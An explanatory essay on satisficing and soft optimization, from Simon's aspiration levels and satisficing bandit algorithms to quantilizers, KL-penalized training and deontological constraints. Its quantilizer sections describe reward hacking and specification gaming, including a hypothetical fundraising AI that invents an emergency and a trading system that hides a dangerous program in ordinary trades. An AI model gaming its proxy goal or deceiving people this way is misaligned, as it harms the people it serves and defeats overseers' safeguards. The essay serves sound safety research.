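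He used the house seller to show how someone could set the target rationally. Suppose the seller gets one offer a day, equally likely to be anything from $10,000 to $20,000, and has to sell within ten days. Simon proved that the best acceptance price today is whatever the seller can expect to get by waiting. On the last day they have to accept any offer, which averages $15,000, so on the ninth day they should accept anything above $15,000. That gives them an even chance of selling for $17,500 on average, and otherwise they expect $15,000. Before the ninth day they therefore expect $16,250, which is the right acceptance price for the eighth day. Continuing backward gives about $18,500 for the first day. On average, the seller gets:

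| | 10 days to sell | 100 days to sell |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the first offer above $15,000 | $17,500 | $17,500 |
| Sets the best acceptance price each day | $18,600 | $19,800 |
| Knows every offer in advance and takes the highest | $19,100 | $19,900 |

The seller who sets the best price each day chooses these targets by maximizing the expected price, despite looking like a satisficer. Simon pointed out that this takes almost complete information about future offers. A seller without it would probably start with a high price, watch what offers come in and adjust.

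Whether adjusting a target amounts to slow maximizing depends on the rule for adjusting it. Suppose you eat out once a week, and the restaurants in town are worth 3, 6, 4, 10 and 8 to you, in the order you come across them. Your target starts at 2, so you're happy with the first restaurant. If your target then moves halfway toward your latest result each week, it rises to 2.5, then 2.75, but never passes 3, so you keep going back to the first restaurant even though it's the worst in town.

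Now suppose you always aim for at least 1 more than you got last time, and lower your target only when no restaurant meets it. You go from 3 to 6 and then to 10. You look for an 11, don't find one, and go back to 10. This is maximizing, though it takes several rounds. If a restaurant worth 12 opened, you would find it the next time you looked, so this rule also benefits from a wider search.

Targets based on past results can still work well when other people are involved. In a 1998 model by Karandikar, Mookherjee, Ray and Vega-Redondo, two players with such targets repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If the targets change slowly, with an occasional small random shift, the players end up cooperating most of the time. Two maximizers who each considered only the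 current round would always defect and earn less.

The economist Reinhard Selten developed a theory of moving targets for agents with several goals, beginning with a 1962 paper with Heinz Sauermann. A firm might have separate targets for profit, market share and cash reserves, with no common scale for comparing them. If it thinks it can raise a target by one step without giving up the others, it does so, starting with the most urgent goal. If it can't meet its current targets, it lowers one it chose in advance for this purpose. With better predictions, the firm can get closer to the limit of what it can achieve. But it may end up with high profits and a small market share, or the other way round, depending on where it started and which goals it treats as urgent. Better predictions don't help it choose between these outcomes, because it has no overall ranking of them.

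### Learning which options are good enough

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among options whose average payoffs it doesn't know, and it learns about an option only by trying it.

Suppose three places near your office serve a good lunch 70%, 50% and 40% of the time, and you're content with 60%. Write S for your target and μₜ for the true average of the place you choose on day t. Your total shortfall is

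Σₜ max(S − μₜ, 0),

so a visit to the 50% place adds 0.1 and a visit to the 70% place adds nothing. You can't make up for a bad choice by doing better than your target on another day.

Michel, Hajiabolhassan and Ortner (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Satisficing in Multi-Armed Bandit Problems*, analyze a very simple algorithm. Try every option once. After that, if any option's average so far is at least S, choose the one with the highest average, and otherwise choose at random. They prove that if the best option is better than S, the expected total shortfall never exceeds

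Σ (Δᵢ + 2/Δᵢ + 2Δᵢ/D²),

where the sum is over the options below the target, Δᵢ is how far option i falls below it, and D is how far the best option exceeds it. For the three lunch places this comes to about 90, whether you eat there for a year or a million years. The more often you have tried the 70% place, the less likely its average is to dip below 60% and send you elsewhere, so you can expect only a limited number of further visits to the others.

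A maximizer can't stop exploring in this way, because it can never be completely sure that the 50% place isn't really the best. It has to go back now and then to check. Standard algorithms try each inferior option a number of times that grows at least in proportion to log T, where T is the total number of choices. The maximizer's shortfall from your 60% target therefore keeps growing, but slowly. Once the logarithm dominates, the shortfall after a million lunches is only about twice what it was after a thousand.

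An earlier paper, *Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (2015), suggested that a satisficer's shortfall must also grow with log T unless it tolerates some doubt about whether its choice is good enough. Michel and colleagues found that the paper's proof wrongly assumed the agent has to identify every option above the target, when one is enough.

However, shortfall measures success by the satisficer's own standard. If a fourth place serves a good lunch 90% of the time but your first meal there is bad, you may settle on the 70% place and never go back. You then miss an average of 200 good lunches in every thousand, while a maximizer's losses compared with the best place grow only with log T.

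A target between the best and second-best options avoids this problem. With the original three places, only the 70% one meets your 60% target, so if you find it and stay there, you're also maximizing. Even your total loss compared with the best option then stays below a fixed limit, which the maximizer can't achieve. But the comparison is uneven, because you know from your target that one of the places is better than 60%, and the maximizer doesn't. To set such a target deliberately, you would need to know roughly how good the best and second-best places are.

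With a very large number of options, trying each one would take too long. There may also be many that are only just below the target, and it takes about 1/δ² trials to recognize that an option falls short by δ. The algorithm proposed by Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024), in *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, works in rounds:

1. Run an ordinary maximizing algorithm for a while, then pick at random from the choices it made.
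2. Try the picked option a fixed number of times.
3. Keep using it until a cautious estimate of its average falls below the target. Then start a new, longer round.

A good maximizing algorithm mostly chooses options that are nearly the best, so a random pick from its choices becomes increasingly likely to meet the target. The expected total shortfall stays below a fixed limit even with infinitely many options, as long as the best one exceeds the target. With finitely many options, halving the distance between the target and the best option roughly doubles the total shortfall, so ambitious targets are harder to learn to meet. If no option meets the target, the satisficing algorithm does about as well as the maximizing algorithm it uses. Hajiabolhassan and Ortner prove a similar fixed limit in *Online Regret Bounds for Satisficing in MDPs* for problems where each choice affects which situations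 the agent faces later.

If you had good forecasts of the lunches from the start, you would avoid some of the early bad ones. You could avoid at most the total shortfall, which is limited, so better prediction has limited value to this satisficer.

### When the target affects the forecasts

In some models of satisficing, the target also affects what the agent believes. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, study an agent that always chooses the option with the highest

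(share of past choices) × (average payoff − target).

Suppose your target is 60%, and you've had 80 lunches at place A and 20 at place B:

| | Average at A | Average at B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither meets the target | 50% | 40% | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Both meet the target | 70% | 80% | 0.08 | 0.04 |

You try B, the less familiar place, when neither place is good enough, but you stay with the familiar one when both are, even though B has done better so far. Foraging animals similarly tend to choose variable food sources when they expect to get less than they need, and reliable ones when they expect enough.

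Shinriki and colleagues show that the agent's choices are the same as if it estimated each option's payoff as

share × average + (1 − share) × target

and took the highest estimate. This resembles the way a Bayesian combines data with a prior belief, where the prior belief is that every option exactly meets the target. But an ordinary prior has a fixed strength, and this one gets stronger for an option whenever the agent chooses something else. In a simulation with a target of 60%, the agent tried an option that paid off 20% of the time and then abandoned it. Its estimate for that option drifted back up to 60%, although it still had all the data.

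A better predictor wouldn't make that mistake, but the agent would no longer have a way to decide when to explore. So we can't simply improve this agent's predictor and keep its decision rule fixed.

The model also shows that an agent that keeps an unreachable target can collect evidence forever without making much use of it. In 1,000 simulations with eight options and a target of 100%, an agent that kept this target never settled on an option, and its total loss compared with the best option grew in proportion to time. Lowering the target in response to the data reduced the loss considerably.

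### Planners that accept any valid plan

Computer scientists call a planning program "satisficing" if it looks for any sequence of actions that reaches a goal, rather than an optimal one, such as the shortest. *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions* (Hansson and Mayer 2013, an older conference paper reposted that year) explains that a program guaranteeing the shortest plan has to find it and also verify that no shorter one exists. For most applications, the time this takes grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

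For example, suppose a robot must rearrange stacks of numbered blocks into new stacks. It can put every block on the table and then build the new stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. Finding the shortest plan is much harder. If the work doubles with each extra block, a computer 1,000 times as fast can handle only about ten more blocks. But if the robot accepts the simple plan, the work is roughly proportional to the number of blocks, so the faster computer can handle about 1,000 times as many blocks.

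A faster computer doesn't shorten this planner's plans for a given set of blocks, but it does let the planner solve much larger problems. Whether the planner has a ceiling therefore depends on whether we measure plan length or problem size.

Many planners quickly find a valid plan and then look for better ones. LAMA, which won the satisficing division of an international planning competition in 2008, keeps looking until its time runs out, in effect raising its target after each success.

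Hansson and Mayer also point out a paradox in demanding the best solution when thinking time counts against the solution. To be sure that a plan is the best, the agent has to check alternatives, but that checking makes the solution worse than if the agent had gone straight to the same plan.

### Aiming for an exact average

A satisficer whose target is at least three apples is also satisfied with 300. In the SatisfIA project, a group led by the mathematician Jobst Heitzig designs agents that aim for a particular expected amount, so too much also counts as a failure. The group hopes to avoid the extreme actions that maximizing can produce.

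An agent could hit an average by tossing a suitably weighted coin and then either maximizing or minimizing. The group rejects this as far too dangerous. An agent told to restore the Earth's earlier average temperature might choose at random between causing an ice age and causing runaway warming.

Its own algorithm first works out the lowest and highest expected totals the agent could get from each situation and each action. It then passes the target from step to step. In one example, the agent goes shopping for apples. It can walk to the market, which always works, or take public transport, which gets it there in time with probability 2/3 and otherwise leaves it with nothing. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples.

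| | Lowest expected number of apples | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 |
| Take public transport | 2 | 4 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |
| Already at the market | 3 | 6 |

Suppose the target is 3 apples and the agent is considering public transport. The target is halfway between 2 and 4, so if the agent reaches the market, its new target is halfway between 3 and 6, which is 4.5. It then buys one pack or two with equal probability, and its overall average is 2/3 × 4.5 = 3. The target goes up on arrival to make up for the times the agent doesn't get there.

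If an action can't reach the target by itself, the agent mixes it with another one. For a target of 1 apple, it could stay at home half the time and take public transport with a target of 2 the other half. The expected total provably equals the starting target if that target is achievable and the agent's model of the world is correct.

Better prediction therefore brings this agent's average result closer to its target. If public transport gets to the market 90% of the time but the agent thinks it gets there two-thirds of the time, the agent brings home 4.05 apples on average instead of 3. With a perfect model it brings home exactly 3 on average, and more intelligence can't raise that average. But there are usually many ways to reach the same average, and the agent could use extra ability to choose one whose results vary less or one with fewer side effects.

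*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. The target becomes a region, such as "ten apples or oranges in total, for at most €1 each". The agent tracks what it can achieve using a few reference plans, at least one more than the number of quantities. With a single quantity, these are the plans that maximize and minimize it, so the agent has to work out what a maximizer would do even though it doesn't aim to maximize. The number of calculations at each step grows only in proportion to the number of available actions, so the method doesn't have to search every possible plan.

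### Meeting the target even if the forecasts are wrong

Robust satisficing is a rule for decisions when forecasts may be badly wrong and nobody can say how likely different errors are. The agent chooses the option that would still meet its target under the widest range of errors. The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed a mathematical version called info-gap theory.

Suppose investment A has a forecast return of 10 and loses up to 2 for each unit of error in the forecast. Investment B has a forecast return of 8 and loses up to 1 per unit. If you need a return of at least 5, A can tolerate an error of 2.5 and B an error of 3, so you choose B. If you need at least 7, A can tolerate 1.5 and B only 1, so you choose A.

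This version of the rule doesn't depend on how large the errors are likely to be. If your predictor improves until its errors are never larger than 1, you are guaranteed at least 8 from A and at least 7 from B. With a target of 5, you still choose B, because it would meet the target under a larger error than A would. Even with perfect forecasts, you would choose B and get 8 instead of 10.

Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad assess robust satisficing in *Tough enough?* (2022). They focus on a related approach that Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research organization, use for long-term policy, in which analysts test each policy against many possible futures. One of their two main challenges is that the rule may depend on unstated assumptions about probability. If a policy meets its target in 900 out of 1,000 simulated futures, that may sound impressive only because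 we assume the futures are about equally likely, which is the kind of assumption the rule was meant to avoid.

They also question why an agent that cares about robustness should satisfice when it could instead choose the option with the best guaranteed result. With errors of up to 3, that would be B, which guarantees 5 while A guarantees only 4. Once the errors are smaller than 2, the agent would switch to A. Mogensen and Thorstad don't reject robust satisficing, and they look to decision theory and the theory of voting for reasons to adopt it. In the investment example, though, the agent that seeks the best guarantee can benefit from a better predictor, unlike the robust satisficer.

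## Quantilizers: a deliberate limit on how far prediction is exploited

A quantilizer guards against a flawed goal, whereas robust satisficing guards against bad forecasts. It can do this even if nobody knows what is wrong with the goal. Jessica Taylor designed it for cases where the designers can specify only a proxy goal but trust some base distribution of actions. The fraction q sets how far the agent may depart from that distribution to score well on the proxy, and also limits how much the agent can gain from better prediction.

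### How a quantilizer chooses

Suppose a school asks an AI system to plan a fundraiser, and the system's goal counts only the money raised. Its base distribution is what the parents would suggest:

| Plan | Share of parents | Money raised | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent an emergency and ask for donations | 1% | $10,000 | 10% | 100% |
| Auction | 4% | $4,000 | 40% | 0% |
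| Sponsored run | 15% | $3,000 | 50% | 0% |
| Raffle | 30% | $2,000 | 0% | 0% |
| Cake sale | 50% | $1,000 | 0% | 0% |

The quantilizer starts with the plan that raises the most and goes down the list until it has covered 10% of the base distribution. This includes all of the first two plans, which together make up 5%, and a third of the sponsored run's 15%. It then multiplies these shares by ten so that they add up to 100%, and draws a plan at random.

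The quantilizer raises $4,100 on average, compared with $1,810 for a randomly chosen parent's plan. The maximizer raises $10,000 but lies every time. The quantilizer lies one time in ten, which is still ten times as often as the parents would.

### Taylor's two results

Write B(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer takes it. Actions inside the top fraction have Q(a) = B(a)/q, an action on the boundary has less, and all others have 0. So for every action,

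Q(a) ≤ B(a)/q.

Now let c(a) be the harm that action a does, in any respect the goal leaves out. Harm is never negative, so

expected harm = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ B(a)c(a).

The sum on the right is the expected harm of the base distribution, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times as large, which is Taylor's guarantee. For example, if the base distribution leads to a disaster once in 100,000 times, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 1,000 times. The guarantee holds even if the designers don't know which actions are disastrous.

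Taylor also shows that no procedure can get a higher expected utility than a quantilizer while guaranteeing at most 1/q times the base distribution's expected harm, however harmful each action turns out to be.

1. P(a) can't exceed B(a)/q for any action. If it did for some action, all of the harm might come from that one action, and the procedure would break its guarantee.
2. Each action therefore has a maximum probability of B(a)/q. To get the highest expected utility, the procedure should give the best action its maximum, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.
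3. That is exactly what a quantilizer does.

The proof also shows why the agent has to choose at random. If people would take an action only once in a million times, an agent that always takes it makes it a million times as likely, and nothing guarantees that it is harmless. This answers a reader of *Explained simply quantilizers*, an introduction to the idea, who asks why the agent shouldn't always take the action at the 95th percentile, which is good without being extreme.

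Another reader compares the problem to parenting: their children earn points for trying new foods, and argue that a trivial change to an old food makes it a new one. If the base distribution is fixed, even a very intelligent agent can't use a similar trick to fill the top tenth with thousands of small variations on one dangerous plan, because splitting a plan into a thousand versions also splits its probability. All the versions together are still at most 1/q times as likely as they were under the base distribution.

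### The exchange rate between quality and harm

If the quality of actions in the base distribution is normally distributed, this is how much better than average the quantilizer's choice is, in standard deviations:

| q | Harm limit, compared with the base distribution | Average quality, perfect forecasts | Average quality, forecasts with r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 times | 1.75 | 0.88 |
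| 0.01 | 100 times | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 3.37 | 1.68 |

Each tenfold increase in the harm limit improves quality by less than the one before. The first adds 1.75, the second 0.91 and the third 0.70. But no other method with the same harm limit achieves higher average quality. For instance, taking the best of 100 random draws from the base distribution also has a harm limit of 100, but it averages only 2.51.

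Better forecasts improve the quantilizer's results, as in the earlier example with 100 options, but don't change its harm limit. The actual harm may rise, but only up to that limit. Suppose the school's system wrongly predicted that an invented emergency would raise only $500. It would rank that plan last and never choose it. With accurate forecasts, it would choose the plan 10% of the time.

Even perfect prediction can't make a quantilizer likely to choose something that the base distribution almost never produces. Suppose there is a plan worth 1,000 that people would think of once in a billion tries. With q = 0.001, the quantilizer chooses it at most once in a million times, so the plan adds at most 0.001 to its average result. A maximizer that found the plan would choose it every time. The same limit keeps disasters rare, because it depends only on how probable an action is under the base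 distribution and not on whether the action is good.

In *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, Gillen (2023) suggests thinking of a 0.001-quantilizer over human actions as having about the intelligence of a one-in-1,000 person, but warns that this comparison is very rough.

### Many decisions in a row

Most useful work takes many decisions, and the harm limit can then grow very quickly. Taylor shows this with two games in which you name a number from 0 to 1 and earn that amount. The base distribution is uniform, and q is 1/8.

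One approach is to quantilize each game separately, so that both numbers come from the top eighth, between 0.875 and 1. The other is to quantilize the pair, drawing at random from the best eighth of all pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5.

| Method | Average total | Harm limit |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 1.00 | 1 |
| Quantilize the pair | 1.67 | 8 times |
| Quantilize each game | 1.88 | 64 times |

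Suppose harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. If both numbers are chosen at random, this happens one time in 64. If you quantilize each game separately, it happens every time, 64 times as often. If you quantilize the pair as a whole, it happens one time in eight.

With more decisions, the difference becomes enormous. Suppose an agent makes ten unrelated decisions, the quality of each is normally distributed, and its forecasts are perfect:

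| Method | Total quality | Harm limit |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% of each decision | 26.7 | 100¹⁰ times |
| Top 63% of each decision | 6.0 | 100 times |
| Top 1% of complete ten-decision plans | 8.4 | 100 times |

To keep the overall limit at 100, the agent should quantilize complete plans, but it then gains only 0.84 per decision, compared with 2.67 for a single decision. The gain per decision falls to 0.27 with 100 decisions and to 0.027 with 10,000. With a fixed overall limit, the agent behaves more and more like its base distribution as its tasks get longer, however well it predicts.

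The agent can do much better if the harms from different decisions simply add up. Quantilizing each decision then multiplies its harm, and therefore the total harm, by at most 1/q. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends this approach to problems where each decision affects which situations come next. It also gives an efficient algorithm, so quantilizing over many steps isn't fundamentally harder to compute than maximizing.

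But Taylor warns that assuming harms add up can be dangerous. She imagines an AI system that buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution is a coin toss, so the system can make either choice at most twice as likely as the coin does, and if harms added up, the total could at most double. Another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes runs the record as a program. The trading system could write a dangerous program this way, although every trade looks ordinary. Coin tosses would produce that particular record with probability 1 in 2^1,000,000.

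Gillen's answer is to work out the distribution over complete plans, but to draw the steps one at a time, each depending on the steps before. In the two-game example, an agent that has drawn 0.9 for the first number draws the second from between 0.6 and 1, and one that has drawn 0.6 draws the second from between 0.9 and 1. This gives the same pairs as quantilizing them directly, so the limit is still 8. It also lets the agent plan step by step, as any practical planner must. But the agent has to know how the steps depend on each other, and a commenter on Gillen's essay doubts that plans can often be split up exactly.

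### Where the base distribution comes from

The guarantee depends on how good the base distribution is. MIRI gives the example of a system whose goal is to reduce cancer rates, which it could do by making some other fatal illness more common. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose this plan if the base distribution assigns it very low probability.

Suppose the designers instead draw from all possible strategies by writing computer programs at random, one coin toss per bit. Any particular n-bit program then has a probability of about 1 in 2ⁿ. If q is also 1 in 2ⁿ, the best n-bit program is enough to fill the whole top fraction by itself, so the quantilizer always does at least as well as that program. It therefore does as well as a maximizer that can choose any program of up to about n bits.

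With q = 0.001, this is only about ten bits, which is too short for a program that does anything useful. Getting good results would require a far smaller q, but then the top fraction could include a program that searches for the plan with the highest score and carries it out. A quantilizer over all possible strategies is therefore either nearly useless or nearly a maximizer. Human actions make a better base distribution because useful actions are common among them, so q can be larger.

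The designers could collect people's actions and train a predictor to imitate them. But a very good predictor may give nearly all the probability to one action, which leaves the quantilizer little to choose from. Suppose one action has a probability of 99.5% and q is 0.01. Even if all the other actions are better, they fill only half of the top 1%, so the quantilizer takes the usual action at least half the time. The designers could widen the distribution by predicting what people would do if the options came in a different order, or if the room were slightly warmer. These variations may be harmless in most cases, but a warmer room matters when the decision is whether to wear a jacket.

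A poor imitation causes the opposite problem. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies a closely related method for training language models, in which developers reward the model for good answers but penalize it for moving too far from a base model that only imitates text. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log[P(a)/B(a)] over the agent's choices, which Ortega and Braun also used for the commuter who departs from a habit. For a quantilizer, the divergence is log(1/q) if no action falls on the boundary. But a limit on this average doesn't limit each action separately. Suppose an agent follows the base distribution 99% of the time, and otherwise takes an action that has a one-in-a-million chance under that distribution. The agent makes this action 10,000 times as likely, yet its KL divergence is about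 the same as that of a quantilizer with q = 0.92, which could make the action at most 1.09 times as likely.

Cohen and colleagues' main concern is the base model. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. An ideal imitator that learns from a limited number of examples can't be sure what people would do in a situation unlike any it has seen. It has to give some probability to every simple pattern of behavior.
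2. "When something unprecedented happens, do whatever earns the most reward" is a simple pattern.
3. The imitator therefore gives this pattern some probability, even if people would never behave that way, and an agent trained to earn reward can exploit it.

More training data hardly helps, because simple new events keep happening. The researchers prove that, as data accumulate, the limit designers can safely allow grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without bound. They also trained a language model with such a penalty and found that it exploited its base model's uncertainty, a result they describe as bad but not catastrophic.

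Their proof is about KL limits, but a quantilizer that uses an imitator has the same weakness, because its guarantee is relative to the imitator, not to people. Suppose people would cause a disaster once in 100,000 times, but in an unfamiliar situation the imitator gives it a chance of 1 in 1,000. With q = 0.01, the upper bound on the quantilizer's chance of causing the disaster rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. Cohen and colleagues suggest an imitator that asks a person for help whenever it is unsure, which would avoid the problem in theory. But nobody can run their ideal version, and they don't yet have an approximation to test.

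### Ordinary actions with large hidden effects

Taylor also worried that ordinary actions may already have enormous effects that nobody notices. Leaving home a minute later might change who meets whom, and eventually who is born. Suppose half of all ordinary actions do 1,000 units of hidden good and the other half do 1,000 units of hidden harm. These effects cancel out on average. But if the actions in the quantilizer's top fraction happen to be the harmful ones, it will do harm with no hidden good to offset it.

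Taylor's guarantee is useless here. The base distribution's expected harm is 500, so with q = 0.01 the limit is 50,000, which is more harm than any action can cause. In practice, if the hidden effects are unrelated to the agent's ranking, they should still cancel out among the actions it chooses, but the guarantee doesn't ensure this.

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, works out when quantilization offers the best guarantee. He splits the true value of an action into the explicit reward U, which the agent knows, and a hidden reward I. He assumes that the hidden reward of the human demonstrations averages at least −k, because good teachers who leave something out of the stated goal should at least get it right in their own behavior. Which procedure has the best guaranteed result then depends on what else the designers know about the hidden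 reward:

| Hidden reward | Best procedure | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|---|
| Never above 0 | Quantilizer | Its average U − k/q |
| Never below −c | Maximizer, or exact imitation | Highest U − c, or the base distribution's average U − k |
| Could be anything | Exact imitation | The base distribution's average U − k |

In Taylor's original setting, the hidden reward is never above 0, so actions can be worse than they look but not better, and there are no hidden benefits to lose. If the hidden reward is never below −c, maximizing can do only limited damage, so there is less reason to restrain it. If the hidden reward can take any value, even a slight departure from the demonstrations could be arbitrarily bad, because the agent might be giving up huge hidden benefits.

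Carey adds that many methods combine imitation and optimization by scoring each action on both and taking the one with the highest weighted total. These methods can also do arbitrarily badly, because they may choose one action that people would almost never take.

The case for quantilizing is strongest for a limited task, where people's own methods are safe and nothing very good happens by accident. It is weaker for an agent that acts freely in the world, where large hidden effects, both good and bad, seem likely.

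### Letting the limit depend on the quality of the goal

With a fixed q, a quantilizer's results level off once its forecasts are perfect. But the designers could choose q according to how far they trust the proxy. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a simple version of this. An agent can stay in any state, and each state shows it a reward between 0 and 1. In a few states the displayed reward is wrong and the true reward may be 0. A maximizer might stay in one of those states forever.

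The quantilizer picks at random from the states whose displayed reward is above a threshold. If at most 0.1% of states display a wrong reward, the best threshold is about 0.97. Assuming that displayed rewards are spread fairly evenly, at least 3.2% of states exceed it. At most one in 32 of those displays a wrong reward, so the agent's true reward averages at least about 0.94. If at most 0.001% of states could display a wrong reward, the threshold would rise to 0.997 and the guaranteed average to about 0.99.

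Taylor applies a similar idea to any goal in *Another view of quantilizers* (2016). Suppose the proxy U differs from the true utility V by at most k on average over the base distribution. We can treat this error as a kind of harm, so it is at most k/q on average over the quantilizer's choices. Its true results therefore average at least

(average U of its choices) − k/q.

Reducing q raises the first term but also increases the deduction. Taylor shows that some quantilizer gives the best guarantee of any procedure, and that the agent should do nothing if even this guarantee is negative. For proxy scores that follow a standard normal distribution, the best choices of q are:

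| Average error k | Best q | Average proxy score | Guaranteed true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18% | 1.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 2.6% | 2.32 | 1.94 |
| 0.001 | 0.33% | 3.02 | 2.72 |
| 0.0001 | 0.04% | 3.62 | 3.36 |

If the average error is above about 0.4, the agent does nothing. As the proxy improves, q shrinks and the guaranteed result keeps rising. The method for setting q is part of the decision rule, so the rule stays fixed while the limit loosens. The agent has no definite ceiling, as long as the base distribution gives some probability to better and better actions.

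However, better forecasts reduce k only to the extent that the errors come from forecasting. If the goal leaves something out, the proxy is wrong even when every forecast is right. Suppose half of an average error of 0.02 comes from poor forecasts and the other half from an omission in the goal. Perfect forecasts would reduce k to 0.01, and the guarantee would stay at 1.94 until somebody improved the goal.

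Gillen generalizes this method. Instead of using a single proxy, his agent assigns probabilities to a range of possible utility functions, with a guaranteed limit on how badly these probabilities fit the truth, averaged over the base distribution. It chooses the distribution of plans with the best worst-case result. That distribution is often a quantilizer's, but sometimes the agent also leaves out the plans with the highest scores because it is too unsure of their value.

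Designers could get the guaranteed limit by testing the proxy on examples they hadn't used to build it, or from statistical theory. The theoretical limits can be much higher than the actual error. Gillen mentions one that guarantees an error of at most about 16% for a program that reads handwritten digits, when its actual error is probably about 1.8%. If a proxy's true average error is 0.01 but the designers can only guarantee that it is at most 0.1, they would set q at 18% rather than 2.6%, according to the table, which more than halves the guaranteed result.

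Testing may also miss rare errors. Suppose the proxy is badly wrong about one action in 100,000. If the designers test it on 1,000 random actions, they have a 99% chance of missing the error. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) describes the same problem with AI systems that judge other systems' answers. A judge may agree with experts on typical answers but greatly overrate a few unusual ones. The paper reports two experiments, one on writing clinical notes and one on flattering users. Asking experts to label more of the model's own answers didn't solve the problem, but choosing the examples more carefully reduced it. Gillen limits the damage from missed errors by assuming that true utility always lies between 0 and 1. That assumption is harder to defend when the worst outcomes are much worse than anything in the tests.

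Even a well-chosen limit might not last. One reader of the essay points out that people will always be tempted to let the agent optimize slightly more, since each small step does little extra damage. Gillen agrees, but hopes people will be less inclined to change q if they calculated it from evidence instead of choosing it by hand.

### Experiments

Carey tested quantilizers on three simple computer games, each with a proxy goal that a maximizer could exploit:

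| Game | Proxy goal | True goal | Human games recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Stay far to the right | Reach the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | Lean forward | Travel far without falling | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Score points | Score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

He ranked the recorded games by the proxy goal and trained neural networks to imitate those in the top fraction q, for values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01. He compared these quantilizers with an imitator trained on all the recorded games and with programs trained to maximize the proxy.

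The maximizers did well on the proxy and badly on the true goal in all three games. The robot, for example, leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in every game, but they did not always beat plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than the imitator, while larger values of q made little difference. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

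This result is surprising given the theory. Only pinball met the conditions for Taylor's guarantee, because its hidden reward was never positive, yet the quantilizers did best in Hopper. Carey notes that the quantilizers had only a sample of human play and imitated it imperfectly. The samples may have been too small for low values of q. The top 1% is about 38 games in Hopper, but only nine in Mountain Car and four in pinball.

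More recent experiments use related methods with larger models. *Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that language models exploit flaws in their proxy goals less when they choose at random among several high-scoring answers than when they always take the top one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "hacking threshold" beyond which stronger selection on the proxy no longer improves the true result.

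People disagree about whether anyone could build a useful quantilizer. *Quantilization*, an overview on an online forum, calls it more a theoretical tool than a practical design. Some readers of the introductory article think it would be easy to make one from a language model that only imitates people. You could draw 1,000 answers from the model, score them, and pick one of the ten best at random. One of these readers still expects the results to be too poor to compete.

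This method takes about 1/q draws to find one acceptable answer, so cheaper computing makes a smaller q affordable. If the cost of drawing and scoring each answer fell to a thousandth, the designers could lower q from 0.001 to one in a million without spending more. If quality were normally distributed, the average quality of the chosen answer would rise from 3.37 to 4.95 standard deviations above the mean, but the limit on expected harm would rise from 1,000 times the baseline to a million times.

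## Rules and constraints: does foresight help an agent that follows them?

A quantilizer makes harmful actions rare, but a rule can forbid them no matter how much the agent expects to gain. Moral philosophers call such a rule a constraint. They call theories with constraints deontological, and theories that judge acts only by their consequences consequentialist.

A constraint usually only rules out some options and leaves the agent to choose among the rest. Foresight could help the agent find out which options the constraint forbids or pick a good one from those that remain.

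### Rules that need prediction and rules that don't

Some rules depend only on surface features of an act, which an agent can check without forecasting anything. Suppose a bank never lends anyone more than four times their yearly income. If someone who earns $50,000 asks for $220,000, the clerk calculates that the limit is $200,000 and turns the application down.

Suppose the bank buys a computer that predicts perfectly who will repay. If 90 out of every 100 applicants above the limit would repay, the bank can now tell which 90, but it still turns down all 100. The predictions help only with applicants below the limit.

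Other rules take judgment. To follow the rule "do not deceive", you have to predict what other people will believe. Suppose you advertise your car with "engine replaced last year". This is true, but the replacement was a used engine. You assume everyone will realize that, but 40 out of 100 readers will think the engine was new. If you understood better how people read advertisements, you would add the word "used". Better prediction helps you follow this rule until your advertisements mislead nobody.

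A superficial version of the same rule would be "never write anything false", which the original advertisement satisfies. A seller who could predict readers perfectly might even use this skill to write advertisements that are literally true but mislead everyone.

The difference also affects whether Good's theorem applies. A surface rule removes the same options whatever the agent learns about their consequences, so an agent that maximizes among the remaining options never expects to lose from free information. Under a judgment rule, new information can change which options the agent may take, so the theorem no longer applies.

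### The archangel and the prole

The philosopher R. M. Hare held that simple moral rules are for agents with limited foresight. Star's *Two levels of moral thinking* describes two imaginary characters from Hare's 1981 book *Moral Thinking*. The "archangel" sees all the consequences of every action it could take and decides each case on that basis. The "prole" only follows simple rules, and acts reliably well only if more critical thinkers have taught it good rules.

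Real people fall in between. Hare thought they should follow simple rules in everyday life. When the rules conflict or give no clear answer, they should imagine themselves in the position of each person affected and weigh everyone's preferences impartially. They should use the same method to choose and revise the rules.

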